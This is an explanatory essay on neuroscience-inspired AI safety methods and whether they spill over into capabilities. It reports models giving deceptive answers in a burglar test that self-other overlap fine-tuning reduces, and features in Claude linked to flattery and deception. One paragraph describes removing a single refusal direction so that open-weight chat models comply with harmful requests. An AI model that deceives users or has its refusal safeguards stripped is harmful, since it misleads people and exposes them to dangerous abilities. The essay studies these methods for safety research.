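Researchers can also borrow an idea about the brain without using brain recordings. In 2004 Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned women's brains while either they or their partners received painful shocks. Some regions responded in both cases. Research like this led Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues at the company AE Studio to suggest that an AI might deceive people less if it represented itself and others in similar ways.

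They reported tests on three language models in 2024. They wrote pairs of similar prompts, one about what the model itself wanted and the other about a person named Bob. They then fine-tuned each model to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two:

overlap error = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

If one number in the network is 0.9 for the prompt about the model and 0.3 for the prompt about Bob, the squared difference, (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, is included in the average. Fine-tuning brings the two numbers closer together.

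In the main test, the model plays a homeowner who knows which room contains something valuable and doesn't want to lose it. Bob, a burglar with time to search only one room, asks where the valuable object is. The researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model points him to the wrong room.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | General score before | General score after |
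|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The general scores come from MT-Bench, a set of varied questions whose answers another AI marks out of 10. The two larger models lost a little general ability and the smallest stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the method made the models more capable in general.

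It is less clear that the models became honest. The training prompts also involved a choice between a valuable object and a cheap one, so the models may have learned to name the valuable object no matter who asked. The effect carried over to some other stories, but less reliably in the smallest model. Telling a burglar where the valuables are is also honest but not obviously good. A better test would give a model its own reasons to deceive during a long task very different from its training.

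A capable assistant also has to track some differences between itself and others. If it knows that a bridge has closed and the driver doesn't, it must notice that difference to warn her. Too much overlap could therefore make the assistant less helpful, while too little might fail to remove the deception.

Self-other overlap is loosely analogous to empathy. Singer's volunteers felt their own pain and had feelings about their partners' pain, whereas the training only makes two sets of numbers more alike. Still, someone who didn't care about safety would have little reason to use the method.

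### Building AI like a human mind

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, with separate parts for jobs such as perception, memory and planning. The separation could help with assurance. If a robot drove into a pond, engineers could check whether its perception module had failed to detect the water or its planning module had failed to act on the warning.

The roadmap also proposes giving AI some of the assumptions that help children learn, such as that an object still exists when something hides it. Because nobody has written down all of these assumptions, it suggests having a machine learn them from large amounts of human behaviour. One model would predict what people do in a task, a second would write a readable program that explains the behaviour, and a third would work out how to reason well with limited computing power.

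Researchers have started on the first of these. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' own models did.

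Centaur may not have understood the tasks, though. When researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with a request to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original questions. Predicting behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. A good predictor of human choices would help safety researchers who want to know how people will react to an AI, but it would also help advertisers and scammers.

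The full proposal would probably also make AI much more capable. Its stated aim is systems that are "qualitatively safer and more capable than those available today". The roadmap recommends collecting tests on which people still do much better than AI, since these show where human assumptions might help, but a developer who wanted only capability would choose the same tests.

One of the roadmap's examples was the original set of ARC puzzles, in which the player works out a rule from a few coloured grids. In 2024 AI still scored well below humans on them. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 98% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not the kind of cognitive architecture the roadmap proposes. Developers may therefore close many of these gaps without the proposal. It would then add less to AI's capabilities, but there would also be less reason to pursue it.

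Tony Zador's contribution to the roadmap has a similar problem. He proposes an "evolutionary curriculum", in which an AI would first master the skills of simple animals and then build on them, as evolution did. He hopes the AI would make fewer "alien errors", which are mistakes no person would make, such as calling a cow a camel because it is standing on sand. This would make its behaviour easier to predict. But Zador also expects the curriculum to produce machines that learn from less data and act independently in unfamiliar places, which are among the abilities AI companies want most.

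### Examining AI with the tools of neuroscience

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI system, and many of their methods resemble those of neuroscience. A neuroscientist might find out what a cell responds to, silence it to see what the animal can no longer do, or stimulate it to cause a behaviour. Interpretability researchers do the same with the units of an artificial network. Their work is easier in some ways, because they can read every weight and repeat an experiment exactly.

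In one series of studies, researchers found units in an image classifier that seemed to respond to curves. They confirmed this by testing the network on curves of different angles and sharpness, much as Hubel and Wiesel had shown bars of light to cats. They then wrote the weights for a curve detector by hand, and it reproduced the main findings, which was good evidence that they had understood the circuit.

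Most units in language models are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of the share that respond to only one range from 0 to 35%. Neuroscientists met a similar problem and moved from studying single cells to studying patterns across many. A method called a sparse autoencoder does something similar for AI. It rewrites the network's activity as a sum:

activity ≈ strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

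The method keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that only a few patterns are active at once. The idea closely resembles sparse coding, a theory of how the visual cortex represents images.

In 2024 Anthropic used the method to find up to 34 million patterns in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this pattern at a high strength, Claude steered conversations towards the bridge and claimed to be the bridge. They also found patterns connected with flattery and deception. This is a strong result for assurance because it shows that some patterns affect what the model does. But the researchers may have missed other patterns that matter, including dangerous ones.

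Neuroscience methods can also mislead. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried some of them on a simulated 1970s microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, while it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might have called these the "*Donkey Kong* transistors", although each did only a small general-purpose job. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they named part of a network after the one test in which it mattered.

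### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a theory from neuroscience, as well as a method, to examine language models. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, called global workspace theory, in the 1980s. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain run at once without our awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where all the processes can use it.

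For example, a driver may steer almost automatically while talking to a passenger. When a child runs into the road, the sight of the child enters the workspace. The driver can then use the same information to brake, shout a warning and later describe what happened.

The theory gives interpretability researchers something specific to look for in an AI: a small set of information that many parts of the network use and that the model can report. An auditor who found it would have much less to read than someone checking the whole network. She would also need to change that information and see whether the model's answers and actions changed. If they didn't, she might be looking at a by-product of the model's reasoning.

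Even a real workspace might not contain everything an auditor needs. A model might flatter people automatically, just as the driver steers without thinking about it. A large study published in 2025 failed to find some of the brain activity that the theory predicts, but whether the theory is right about the brain matters less, because researchers can test directly whether a language model has a similar structure. Finding one wouldn't settle whether the model is conscious.

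### Does interpretability make AI more capable?

Some interpretability research has helped make AI more capable. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and their colleagues used a task based on induction heads to find weaknesses in an alternative to the transformer, and designed a better version called H3. A developer could make a similar improvement after finding that a workspace limited how many things a model could process at once.

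People can use interpretability to remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and his colleagues studied 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. In each one they found a single pattern of activity that controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Removing the pattern made the models much more willing to comply. This didn't make the models more capable, but it gave people easier access to dangerous abilities they already had.

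New discoveries about the brain may do little to make AI either safer or more capable. Mineault and colleagues think that interpretability researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas from neuroscience, and that neuroscientists now have more to gain from copying them. Many of the remaining neuroscience tools are for handling noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem that people studying AI don't have.

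### A test based on use

Byrnes's split between learning and drives works for some of these proposals. Cognitive architectures are largely about how people learn and what they know at birth, so under his split they would rightly count as capabilities work. Self-other overlap is closer to the social drives, though it changes what a model has already learned rather than giving it a new reward.

The other proposals don't fit the distinction between copying the brain's learning algorithms and copying its drives. Researchers who match a network to V1 copy only some of the ways a brain represents pictures. Interpretability researchers borrow a way of investigating the brain and use it to learn about the AI, so they may not copy anything from the brain itself.

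A more useful test for these cases is whether a developer who didn't care about safety would want the result. If so, the method probably has spillover into capabilities. Evaluating a method also requires asking whether it makes AI safer than the best alternative does, since a useless method can have no spillover.

| Proposal | Would a developer who ignored safety want it? | Does it improve safety more than existing methods? |
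|---|---|---|
| Vision based on V1 | Yes, if it were cheap and worked better | Not so far, because adversarial training does more |
| Speech models trained on fMRI | Yes, they recognise speech better | Nobody has shown this |
| Self-other overlap | Probably not | Possibly, for some kinds of deception |
| Cognitive architectures | Yes, if they learned as quickly as people | Unknown |
| Interpretability | Sometimes, to find faults or improve designs | Potentially, since it could reveal aims that behaviour hides |

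Researchers can quantify part of this test. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and their colleagues scored many language models on general ability and found that the more capable models also tended to do better on several popular safety benchmarks. A method that raises a model's score on one of these benchmarks may therefore have improved only the model's general ability. To show that it did more, researchers would have to compare equally capable models with and without the method.

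Funders could require this comparison before paying for a larger project. For a language model fine-tuned on brain recordings, they could ask how it scores on reasoning, coding and deception compared with a model fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary human answers. If the brain recordings improved reasoning but not honesty, the project would mainly be making AI more capable.

The results would still be provisional. Fu and Dao found a use for induction heads that the people who discovered them were not looking for, and no test of the original work would have measured it.
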